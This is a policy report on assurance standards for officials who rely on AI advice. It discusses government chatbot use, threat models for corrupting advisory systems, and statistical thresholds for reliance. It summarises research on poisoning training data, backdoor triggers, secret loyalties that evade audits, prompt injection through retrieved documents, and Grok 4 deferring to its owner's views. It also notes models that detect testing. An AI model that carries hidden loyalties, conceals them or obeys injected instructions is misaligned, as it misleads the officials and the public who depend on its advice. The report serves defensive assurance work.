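# Assurance standards for officials who rely on AI advice in high-stakes decisions

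## What AI advice officials use and why accurate answers are not enough

Ministers, civil servants, police chiefs, judges and their staff use AI systems to summarise evidence, suggest options, draft briefings and research the law when preparing decisions. Most of these systems are chatbots or writing assistants that run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write replies to requests.

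*Reliance* means letting a system's advice change what an official decides, beyond what the official has checked independently. An official who checks every point in an answer is using the system only as a prompt for their own work. *Assurance* means evidence and argument that justify a given degree of confidence in a stated claim about a system. An assurance standard for AI advice therefore sets out which claims somebody must support, and how strongly, before officials rely on that advice. The claims have to be specific enough to test, which "this tool is trustworthy" is not. For example, a department can test, at least in part, whether its tool describes rival bidders for a contract even-handedly.

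### What officials do with AI today

Public knowledge of what AI advice officials use is patchy because most of it comes from freedom-of-information requests, interviews and purchasing announcements. One direct record is *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), released by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It contains seven questions from Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, with ChatGPT's answers. Several are basic reference questions, on topics such as antimatter and the meaning of digital inclusion. Kyle also asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. ChatGPT gave ten reasons and five possible remedies, without a source or figure for any of them. Nothing in the list is obviously wrong, but the answer kept the question's premise that adoption was slow, and a reader can't tell which of the ten reasons matters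 most.

In response to a further request, DSIT said its other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. The government then rejected requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious", according to *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, an inquiry by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Germany and Switzerland.

In Germany, AlgorithmWatch met a different obstacle when it asked for the official AI prompts of Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister. The ministry answered that he had used no AI chatbots in his function as minister. Yet Wildberger had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one to two hours a day with AI chatbots, Claude in particular, to structure his thoughts. He speaks his loose ideas to the chatbot, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks, and repeats this, usually four or five times. In June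 2026, *Das komfortable Gefühl einer in sich stimmigen Erzählung* (Schach, 2026) reported that AI had apparently written large parts of several of his speeches and guest articles. The ministry confirmed that he used AI (Kurier, *Deutscher Digitalminister Wildberger ließ Reden und Gastbeiträge von KI schreiben*, 2026), and the minister conceded that guest articles had appeared without a label (ntv, *Digitalminister Wildberger ließ Texte von KI schreiben*, 2026). A rule that covers only "official use" would have missed the daily sessions, though they are probably where AI most influenced his decisions.

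The UK government built its own AI tool, Redbox, for civil servants. An official record published in April 2025 by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes it as an assistant for summarising and redrafting documents, with about 2,000 users in the Cabinet Office, DSIT and No 10. AlgorithmWatch reports that by that summer more than 6,000 people were sending it 30,000 messages a week. By October its makers were winding it down. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) quotes the minister responsible as saying that several of the closed pilots were "now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms".

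Those platforms are largely commercial. *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reported that the UK tax authority began with 32,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot and planned 50,000 for 2026. The Cabinet Office chose Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT for 2,500 staff. The Department for Business and Trade instead kept developing its own version of Redbox. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes a tool that checks the quality of submissions to ministers, and a planner for trade negotiations that was still in development.

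In the United States, government-wide purchasing deals have made commercial AI products available to every federal agency, at first for token prices. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing agency, offered every federal agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 through its OneGov programme (GSA, 2025). Six days later it announced Claude at the same price for all three branches of government (GSA, 2025), although FedScoop, a trade news site, noted that approval for Congress and the judiciary was still pending. Gemini cost $0.47 per agency, and that offer now runs to February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). A successor deal for ChatGPT took effect in October 2026, and GSA opened it to legislatures, courts, states and local governments as well as federal agencies. OpenAI says over a million government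 employees already have access (FedScoop, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*).

Suppliers can also change abruptly, so evidence that a department gathers about one product may be of little use a few months later. In early 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and GSA publicly supported the order. By October GSA had signed an expanded deal for Anthropic's Claude, while the company's legal fight with the Pentagon continued (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

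### The case for using it

Supporters of AI advice start from how governments make policy without it. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026), a former Downing Street official, recalls watching a handful of men from the same school settle a policy overnight for announcement in the morning. A larger example is the UK's 2014 probation reform, a £3.7 billion programme that paid 21 private companies by results. Reoffending data takes two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute it to a particular company, so the ministry was paying for results it could not adequately measure. It ran no pilot and overrode the objections of probation staff. Reoffences per reoffender rose by 22 per cent, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. Gilbert says that people who worked in the field could have predicted the failure, and that the same ministry later made another decision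 without reading relevant research on offenders.

An assistant that can search decades of studies in an afternoon removes one excuse for that. In its record on Redbox, DSIT makes a similar claim about tasks that are unmanageable by hand, such as finding the relevant passages across masses of documents. A policy adviser told Dennen and Chernbumroong that their submissions checker challenges weak argument and evidence like "an independent pair of eyes". The tax authority's pilot projected savings of two million staff hours a year.

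None of this measures whether decisions improved. The hours saved are a projection, and the adviser was praising clearer documents that colleagues send back less often. Still, the baseline Gilbert describes is low enough that an imperfect tool could improve on it, and a standard that compared AI advice with an ideal civil service would use the wrong benchmark.

### How an advisory system produces an answer

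An official consults an *advisory system*, which is the model together with its instructions, document sources, tools and settings, as the official uses it. The system produces an answer in roughly five steps.

1. Training. A developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, until it predicts the next word well across a huge body of text, then trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers. This does much to settle which facts and views the model will tend to put forward.
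2. Instructions. The supplier or the department writes standing instructions that reach the model along with every question. They might cover tone, format or subjects to avoid, and the official usually never sees them.
3. Documents. Where the official supplies files, software can pick out the passages that look most relevant to the question and pass those to the model. NHS England's *Redbox Copilot* describes this arrangement in an early version of Redbox. Passages that the software leaves behind have no effect on the answer.
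4. Settings. Someone chooses which model answers, whether it can search the web, how much of the earlier conversation it receives and how much randomness goes into its wording.
5. Writing. The model produces the answer a fragment of a word at a time, picking each from a range of probable continuations. The same question can therefore get two different answers.

The Redbox record shows that the advice an official receives can depend on more than the model itself. Users could switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The software converted every file to plain text, which could remove tables, headings and footnotes, and policy papers often put their caveats in footnotes. The team typically released a new version more than once a week, so an official could have used slightly different systems within the same week.

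DSIT put Redbox through security testing and a data protection assessment. According to the record, the tool also passed its makers' own tests, but the record does not describe them. The purpose was to provide access to the models, "not to evaluate, improve or rank them". The security testing and data protection assessment therefore offer assurance about the safekeeping of documents, but do not support any claim about the advice.

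*Integrity* here means that no one has made secret or unauthorised changes to the model, its data or the computers that train and run it. A system can have integrity and still give misleading advice.

### A briefing without a false sentence

Suppose a health minister must decide by Friday whether to extend a scheme that monitors heart patients at home with a device. The file is 300 pages long, so the minister's office asks its AI system for a short briefing.

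> Emergency readmissions fell by 18 per cent in the twelve pilot hospitals. Nine in ten patients who answered the survey would recommend the service. Extending it nationally would cost £40 million a year, less than 1 per cent of hospital spending. Some clinicians have raised concerns about workload. The minister could extend the scheme nationally, extend it in stages, or close it in March, which would end support for 6,000 patients.

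Every sentence in the advice is true, and an official can find the page in the file that supports it. But the file also shows that readmissions fell by 15 per cent in similar hospitals without the scheme, so the scheme can explain only about three percentage points of the fall. One patient in five answered the survey. The "some clinicians" mentioned in the advice work in nine of the twelve hospitals. A programme of nurse visits, which has been tested in a proper trial, would cost £25 million.

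The omitted comparison misleads most, but other features of the briefing add to the effect. The briefing opens with the benefit and sets the cost beside a very large number, which makes the cost look small. It describes what patients would lose if the scheme closed but mentions no loss from extending it. The list of options looks complete but leaves out the nurse visits. A minister who reads this will probably extend the scheme, perhaps in stages, and will feel that the choice was open.

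A similar omission happened, without causing harm, when researchers for Global Government Forum's *Digital Leaders Study 2024* asked Redbox to summarise ten interview transcripts. Its first answer apparently drew on only six. The researchers could tell that its points agreed with much of their own analysis because they had analysed the transcripts themselves, which is the work a busy official hopes to avoid.

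Human revision may not remove an AI system's influence on a draft. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that when a congressional staffer asks for policy options, one option has to come first, and that the system's initial choices can steer even staff who go on to rework the text heavily. No experiment supports the argument, but anyone who has edited someone else's draft will find it plausible.

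### Error, instability, slant and deliberate corruption

Advice can fail in four ways that call for different evidence.

| Failure | What goes wrong | In the heart-patient briefing | What can bring it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A statement is false, or its source does not exist or does not support it | Readmissions really fell by 8 per cent | Checking the statement against the source |
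| Instability | The substance changes with something that should not matter, such as phrasing or a second run | The nurse visits appear on Tuesday and vanish on Wednesday | Asking the same question many times and in many ways |
| Slant | Selection, order or emphasis leans steadily one way, whether or not anyone meant it to | Comparison groups tend to drop out whenever a scheme involves new technology | Comparing many answers on matched subjects |
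| Deliberate corruption | Someone has secretly changed the system so that its advice serves their ends | Comparison groups drop out only when one device maker stands to gain | Evidence about who could change the system, and examination of the model as well as its answers |

Official guidance deals mainly with error and with bias, meaning discrimination against particular groups. Errors do real harm, as when West Midlands Police relied on a football match that never took place, but they are also the easiest failure to catch by checking one answer at a time. An unstable answer can look sound until someone asks again. AlgorithmWatch asked about the evidence on AI regulation for two politicians' offices with opposite worries, and got opposite verdicts. A slant shows up only across many answers, and a single official rarely sees enough of them to notice it.

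The first three names describe what the advice looks like, while deliberate corruption describes how it came about. The device maker's version of the briefing could be word for word the same as one produced by an accidental slant, but deliberate corruption can be harder to detect by testing. An accidental slant isn't designed to be hidden, so a fair sample of questions has a decent chance of revealing it. Someone who plants a behaviour can tie it to a rare trigger, or confine it to the few decisions that matter to them, and ordinary test questions may then never reveal it. A clean result in a test for slant is therefore weak evidence against corruption.

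The Foundation for American Innovation, following a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, classes systematic ideological bias as a hidden objective, alongside planted triggers and secret loyalties. This report classifies bias by its origin. If someone introduced it secretly and on purpose, it is corruption and a breach of integrity. Bias that came from the training text, or from a model's tendency to agree with the user, is slant, which securing the computers does not address.

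### What a human decision-maker can and cannot vouch for

Governments usually respond to these worries by keeping a person in charge. According to the Redbox record, the tool has no part in decision-making, users are responsible for what they do with its answers, and a footer on each response reminds them to check for errors. The UK's AI Playbook asks for "meaningful human control". AlgorithmWatch objects that such guidance assumes the reviewer can tell what the AI contributed, and that a reviewer could technically comply by skimming a text and approving it. People also show *automation bias*, a tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

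Even an alert reviewer can still lack a fact that matters to the decision. The health minister may pick any option, including one that the briefing left out, but does not know the fact on page 212 that would give anyone a reason to pick it.

Ministers relied on briefings they could not check long before AI, and AlgorithmWatch grants that bias and unclear influence are old problems in government. Humans were involved at every stage of the probation reform. But a minister has some grounds for relying on a civil servant, who can explain what was left out and why, remembers writing the briefing, has a career at stake and works beside colleagues who would notice a pattern of omissions. A model can also generate reasons for its selection, but they may not describe how the selection came about. Another department's view used to be a partial safeguard as well. It is a weaker one if both departments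 consulted the same model, and the Foundation for American Innovation points out that offices in every branch of the US government use the same few models. Apparent consensus among officials may therefore be one model's answer repeated, a risk that AlgorithmWatch also raises.

A simpler difficulty follows from the definition of reliance, which covers only the part of the advice that the official has not checked. The official's own checking therefore cannot justify it. Unless somebody has evidence about the system that supports the unchecked part, the official must check more and rely less. An official can still read all of ten transcripts, but not thousands of documents, which is where supporters expect the most from these tools.

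## Identifying who could corrupt the advice and how

A threat list for an advisory system sets out who could change its advice, which part of the system they could use, and what they would gain. Each list covers one system in one office. A tax authority's drafting assistant and a foreign minister's briefing tool may run on the same model, but they read different documents, and different people have reasons to corrupt them.

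A threat model starts with a list of the system's parts, from the AI model to its settings. Beside each part, the author lists everyone who can alter it or feed text into it, including people with no connection to the department. The author then takes a few real decisions and asks which of those people would benefit if the advice leaned one way. Finally, the author writes a sentence describing how the briefing would read if they succeeded. A threat that can't be described this way, such as "the AI might be compromised", is too vague to test for.

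### Sabotage and subversion

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a threat model from the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides attacks on a model into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model worse at its work, such as by making it less intelligent or efficient. Subversion plants behaviour that serves the attacker, and the model may otherwise work as well as before. A sabotaged adviser might misread treaties and muddle dates, which ordinary performance tests would probably detect, but a subverted adviser could pass those tests and still omit a single fact from one briefing.

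Banerjee and Aarne grade subversion by sophistication. The lowest grade is systematic ideological bias, such as consistent sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party. They consider it the least worrying because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking the model about sensitive topics, although they acknowledge that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. The next grade is a backdoor, where a phrase or some feature of the situation triggers hidden behaviour. The highest grade is a sophisticated secret loyalty, where the model pursues the attacker's goals across many situations without needing a trigger and works out for itself how to help.

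Some attacks fall between these grades. A model might favour one politician, but only in conversations about one subject. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes such cases using two scales, which measure how wide a range of situations activates the loyalty and how freely the model chooses how to act on it. A narrow loyalty is probably the more practical way to corrupt an adviser, since each additional biased answer is another chance of discovery.

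### Training data

Developers train models largely on text from the public web, so an outsider can try to influence a model by publishing something. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray", because the attacker can't control whether the text survives the developer's filters or has the intended effect. It has worked at least once, in 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get round the model's safety restrictions.

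The best-known evidence on how much text an attacker needs to poison a model comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 of these documents, but none did so reliably with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

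Making a model produce gibberish would not help someone who wants to slant a briefing, but Souly and colleagues also tested two other behaviours. A 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and an 8-billion-parameter model learned, through later training, to comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. In both cases the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. Dropping inconvenient comparisons from a policy paper would be a more complex behaviour, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviours or larger models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex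 behaviour in a leading model.

Later experiments on this first stage of training have tried more harmful behaviours, though in smaller models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted text in the training data of models with up to 4 billion parameters. The backdoor survived further training on clean data, of the kind that turns a raw model into a working assistant. Given 32 attempts at each test request containing the trigger, the largest model took the attacker's chosen action at least once on 93 per cent of requests, against 13 per cent for the smallest. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ability. In the main experiments, planted text made up a thousandth of the training data, far more text than Souly and colleagues used. With about 500,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) of planted text, close to the amount in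 the 250 documents, the attack on the largest model still worked some of the time.

Hu and colleagues' more important finding for officials is that ordinary text that would turn up in the target's own files worked much better as a trigger than a strange string of characters that the attacker had to slip in. By extension, an attacker interested in a foreign ministry might not need a special string, since the name of a country or a negotiation could serve as the trigger.

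A general bias seems harder to plant through the web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that an attacker could use public comments under articles to get text into about 0.13 per cent of the documents in a training set, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of one large open collection. They also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that promoted one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With the highest dose of this text, the largest model favoured the promoted company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After further training to follow requests, the gap was 2.6 points, and larger models generally kept less of the effect than small ones.

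These studies differ too much to compare firmly, and none of the models is close in size to those that governments buy. Still, they give some reason to expect that further training on clean data reduces a broad bias more readily than it removes a backdoor. The amount of poisoned data needed may also depend on when the model encounters it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity depends on how far its training has progressed as well as on its size. A threat list shouldn't assume that fewer than 250 poisoned documents are harmless, or that 250 or more will always corrupt a model.

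### Later fine-tuning

After the initial bulk training, the developer fine-tunes the model on smaller and mostly private datasets. A contractor or the department itself may fine-tune it again. Outsiders have few ways to tamper with this data, although they can do it through user ratings if the company trains on them. Insiders have a better chance of poisoning this data than of poisoning web text, according to Banerjee and Aarne, because they can study the filters before writing the poisoned examples and because companies may vet private data less strictly than public data.

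Researchers have worked with larger models at the fine-tuning stage. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters to favour one politician under particular conditions and behave normally otherwise. The 250 figure doesn't fully apply at this stage either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning data to make models favourable towards a chosen target, and success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than the number.

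### Standing instructions, and a model that looked up its owner's views

Anyone who can edit a system's standing instructions can, without any training, make it avoid a topic, prefer a source or list a particular option first. The edit affects the next question an official asks. *Secretly loyal AIs* includes tampering with these instructions among the ways to create a secretly loyal system. The threat list should include the people who can edit them at both the supplier and the department.

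Reading a model's instructions is a sensible precaution, but it would have missed the best-documented case of a model deferring to one person. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reported that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer about Israel and Palestine referred to Musk's views. Willison's blog post *Grok* (2025) reproduced the behaviour on the first attempt by asking which side Grok supported and demanding a one-word answer. Grok's log showed that it searched for Musk's posts on the conflict before answering "Israel".

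The behaviour was inconsistent. Another user who asked the same question saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, the model searched more widely and gave a long answer with a table of arguments for each side. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) described similar searches on abortion and immigration, but none when someone asked about the best type of mango.

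Grok's standing instructions called for sources representing all sides of a controversy and did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that the model looked for Musk's views when a user asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis. It also said it was working on a fix to the model itself.

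*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites the episode as a reason to take such loyalties seriously. On xAI's account it was not a secret loyalty, since nobody had planted it and anyone who opened the log could see the searches. An official whose tool hides its searches would have seen only the one-word answer. xAI's remedy also points to a threat, because a developer that can make political answers more independent by adding one line can make them less independent the same way.

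### Documents and web pages that the system reads

An outsider who wants to influence next month's briefing is more likely to target the documents the system retrieves than the model itself. Poisoned training text has no effect until a new model is trained on it, and may not even then, while a planted page can shape an answer as soon as the system finds it. The page might be false or one-sided, or it might contain a *prompt injection*, meaning hidden instructions that the system follows. The model receives the official's question and the retrieved text together and may fail to distinguish them, so a consultation response or a lobbyist's PDF could include a hidden instruction to ignore the criticisms in other submissions. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which five planted documents per question produced the attacker's intended result more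 than 90 per cent of the time. The attacker's main difficulty with a closed archive is getting the documents in, and a system that searches the open web removes that difficulty.

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, already appears to be publishing for machines on a large scale. The sites mostly republish Russian state media and pro-government bloggers. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, found that they put out some three million articles a year and attracted almost no human readers, according to Riddle, an online journal about Russia. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, found the network's content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and signs that models had absorbed it. The same article can therefore reach an official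 twice, through the model's training and through its searches.

How much this changes answers is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers to relevant questions (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). A later audit, run from Manchester and Bern, put 13 prompts to four chatbots. According to a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), only 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Both tests asked about claims that the Kremlin's outlets had been pushing, so neither measured how often chatbots answer ordinary questions wrongly, and 13 prompts is a small sample.

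More recent reports suggest that the problem persists. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine, some neutral and some loaded, and found that they often cited sources linked to the Russian state, according to Odessa Journal's *AI is advancing Russian propaganda narratives in Europe*. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews in July that Gemini and other chatbots had cited an outlet under EU sanctions, including its claim that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers' bodies in meat products. Ministers would easily recognise that claim as false. A more mundane falsehood about a little-known border region is more dangerous, because few reliable pages compete with the planted ones and the official knows less to test it against.

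### Updates and insiders

Every update raises the questions about training and instructions again. Suppliers keep training their models after release, and a department's own team may keep changing the software around them, as Redbox's did. An attacker could also skip the training process and replace the approved model with a corrupted copy. Banerjee and Aarne take this kind of swap seriously and recommend signed records that let a user confirm which model is running.

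Insiders can reach several of these points at once. At the developer, they include the engineers who prepare training data and the staff who write instructions. Closer to the official, they include whoever runs the computers that host the system, the administrator who chooses its document sources, and perhaps a junior colleague with permission to edit its settings. Departments tend to know less about the people in this second group than about their supplier, so it helps to list them by role and record exactly what each can change.

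### Actors and their motives

Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers of leading AI models. States have money, skilled teams and a history of sabotaging nuclear and industrial equipment, though they risk retaliation if caught. An attacking state might want another government to underestimate the attacker's forces or to doubt an ally. Insiders may act for a foreign intelligence service, for a cause or out of a grievance, and they risk prosecution if caught.

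The developer has its own interests, most obviously in how governments regulate and buy AI, and it may be advising the officials who make those decisions. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about leaders of AI companies than about most other insiders, because leaders can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as business need. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, goes further and treats these leaders as the greatest risk for secret loyalties. It describes a chief executive who has replaced most staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to build a loyalty into the next generation without any other human knowing. These executives would also have a conflict of interest if they judged whether the model had been corrupted.

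A list of threats can easily omit the official's own superiors, who may not need to act in secret. Forethought describes a president who openly requires government AI systems to put presidential directives first. On a smaller scale, a minister's political staff might change the instructions for a department's AI so that its briefings stop listing an option the minister dislikes. If the staff announce the change, the system keeps its integrity and readers can allow for the slant, but concealing it corrupts the system even though the staff were entitled to edit the instructions.

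Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminals and other attackers who want money, because corrupting a leading model is difficult and pays badly compared with theft or ransom. That reasoning seems right for attacks on training data but wrong for attacks through documents the model reads, since a bidder for a large contract could easily hide instructions in its own bid. Banerjee and Aarne do include terrorist groups, which they expect to manage only crude attacks, and AI systems that have developed their own aims and might tamper with the training of their successors.

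### Whether models are capable of secret loyalty

Sceptics could long argue that no existing model was capable of the highest grade of subversion. Banerjee and Aarne themselves wrote that models lacked the situational awareness (a grasp of what they are and where they are running), intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf. They also doubted that a method as crude as poisoning web text could give a model such a precise aim.

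Banerjee returned to the question in May 2026 in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, which sets out three conditions for catastrophic harm. First, the attacker must be able to train the intended loyalty, which Banerjee thinks is already possible or nearly so. Second, the model must be able to hide it. This condition is the least certain, because overseers can read much of a model's written reasoning and close off private channels. Third, the model must be able to do serious damage, which Banerjee expects once AI can do AI research by itself and pass the loyalty on to its successors. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* places the danger at a similar point, when AI matches human experts at AI research.

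By late 2026, a department can no longer reasonably approve an AI system on the ground that the model is too limited to deceive anyone. Models work for long stretches as agents, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes AI systems that increasingly automate the development of their successors and models that can detect when someone is testing them.

Other parts of the sceptic's case have held up better. Public experiments have produced only narrow loyalties, and the same research agenda treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce broad ones. There is no public case of a deployed model with a broad planted loyalty. Banerjee explains that attackers also face practical problems. Later training may erase the loyalty unless the model resists. The training that plants the loyalty may also overshoot, so that an attempt to tilt a model gently towards North Korea's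 view of sanctions could produce one that praises authoritarian governments in general, which would reveal the tampering. Banerjee adds that experiments so far show little sign of overshooting.

These thresholds concern coups and other catastrophes, however, and a far less capable model could tilt a sanctions briefing. It would have to recognise the subject and choose which true facts to include, and any model that can write a usable briefing can do both. When the target is advice to officials, the attacker's main obstacle is getting access to the model, and an attacker without access can still try to tamper with the documents it reads.

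### A threat table for a foreign-policy adviser

Suppose a foreign ministry uses a commercial model, connected to web search and an archive of embassy reports, to brief the minister on whether to extend sanctions against a neighbouring state. The priorities below are judgements for this invented case, based on both how easily someone could carry out each attack and how much it could sway the decision.

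| Point of entry | Who might use it, and why | How the briefing would change | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The sanctioned state, to get the sanctions lifted | It cites several apparently independent sites saying that the sanctions hurt only civilians | High: publishing is cheap, and chatbots have cited such sites |
| Documents from outside the ministry | An exporter that is losing trade | Hidden instructions make the system skip a report on sanctions evasion | High: the sender needs only to get one file into the archive |
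| The ministry's standing instructions | The minister's political staff, to protect an announced position | Easing the sanctions never appears among the options | High: a few people can make the edit in minutes, and readers may never see it |
| The supplier's standing instructions | The developer, to protect its business in the region | It plays down evidence against the developer's local partners | Medium: easy for the supplier, but exposure would cost it government customers |
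| Fine-tuning | An employee of the supplier working for a foreign service | Evidence of evasion drops out only when the briefing concerns this state | Medium: experiments have planted narrow loyalties, but the attacker needs inside access |
| Updates | A foreign service that has broken into the supplier or host | After a model swap, briefings cast more doubt on allied intelligence | Medium: hard to carry out, but it would undo earlier testing |
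| Public training data | The sanctioned state, to improve its image everywhere | Accounts of the dispute lean towards its version, perhaps only when its name appears | Low to medium: cheap to try, with uncertain results |
| A broad secret loyalty, planted during training | A foreign state or the developer's leadership, to gain lasting influence | Advice on many subjects serves that actor, and the model hides the pattern | Low likelihood but very severe: no public case, and the old argument that models are incapable of it has weakened |

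## Setting how much assurance a decision needs

A threat table ranks the ways someone could corrupt a sanctions briefing, but the foreign ministry still has to decide how much evidence it needs before the minister relies on the system. The amount depends more on the decision than on the tool. The same drafting assistant might help with a visitor-parking policy and a hospital closure, and enough evidence for the parking policy could be far too little for the closure.

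### What raises the bar

How much assurance a decision needs depends first on the size of the possible loss, and almost as much on whether anyone can undo it. A minister who extends the heart-monitoring scheme for one year can stop if the readmission figures are poor, but one who signs a fifteen-year contract has much less room to recover. A judge who sends someone to prison can't give the time back. Checks on an irreversible decision are useful only if they finish before the official commits to it, whereas a fault found two months into a reversible one may still be found in time.

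Time pressure has a similar effect. A briefing that arrives on Thursday evening for a decision on Friday leaves time to check only a few figures, so an attacker who understands how a private office works would target urgent decisions.

Some advice is also much easier to check than other advice. An official can look up a quoted statute in minutes. To find out whether a summary of 3,000 consultation responses leaves out the main objection, somebody has to read a good sample of the responses. Nobody can check a forecast of how a foreign government will react until it has reacted.

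Finally, the assurance needed depends on how many offices use the same model, which a single ministry is badly placed to see. Suppose that twenty ministries each run a 1 in 1,000 risk of corrupted advice on a major decision. If they use unrelated systems, the chance that all twenty go wrong together is negligible. If they share one model with one hidden fault, it could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Each ministry's expected loss is the same either way, so a ministry that calculates only its own risk would see no difference. But the government as a whole is worse off with the shared model, because ministries challenge one another's advice and a shared fault weakens that challenge. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) found in a classification experiment that eight setups of one model agreed more with one another than with human coders, and warned against treating such agreement as independent evidence.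 Since no single ministry has much reason to require more assurance for a widely shared model, a central body has to set that higher standard.

### A threshold for reliance

A simple inequality brings most of these considerations together. Reliance is worthwhile only if

B > p(1 − d)L

where B is the benefit of relying on the advice, compared with what the official would have done without it. The chance that the advice is materially corrupted, meaning corrupted enough to change the decision, is p. The chance that checks catch the corruption in time is d, and L is the loss if they don't. The right-hand side is an expected loss: the corruption has to occur, get past the checks and then do its damage.

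The health minister's briefing can supply some numbers. Say that the AI system saves the minister's office £1,500 of staff time. A corrupted briefing leads the minister to extend the monitoring scheme nationally at £40 million a year, when nurse visits would have done patients as much good for £25 million. One year's loss is £15 million, which makes L 10,000 times B. If the office's checks would catch nine corrupted briefings out of ten, d is 0.9, and the condition becomes

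£1,500 > p × 0.1 × £15,000,000

This holds only if p is below 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Supporters of AI advice could fairly dispute the figure for B. If the system found a trial of nurse visits that overworked staff would have missed, that would be worth far more than a few days of their time. With B at £150,000, the office could accept a p of up to 1 in 10. Gilbert's case for AI in policymaking depends on benefits of this kind, which nobody has measured. B should be the average gain over many briefings, including routine ones, and an office that wants its tool approved has a reason to overestimate it.

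The inequality also treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £15 million as equivalent to a certain loss of £15,000. That is reasonable for a department that makes many such decisions, but too lenient for a war or a constitutional crisis, where the losses cannot be averaged over many cases.

### How many clean tests would support the bound

Suppose the office wants to show by testing that p is below 1 in 1,000. It draws n questions at random from the kind that the system will face, examines every answer, and finds no corruption. If the true rate of corruption is p, the chance of a clean run that long is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the office can rule out any rate that would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. The borderline case is

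(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of (1 − p) is very close to −p. The office therefore needs about 3/p clean tests, a result that statisticians call the rule of three. For a p of 1 in 1,000 that means about 3,000 tests. A single corrupted answer among them raises the requirement to about 4,700.

The number of tests depends heavily on d. With L still 10,000 times B:

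| Chance that checks catch the corruption (d) | Highest tolerable p | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 300 |

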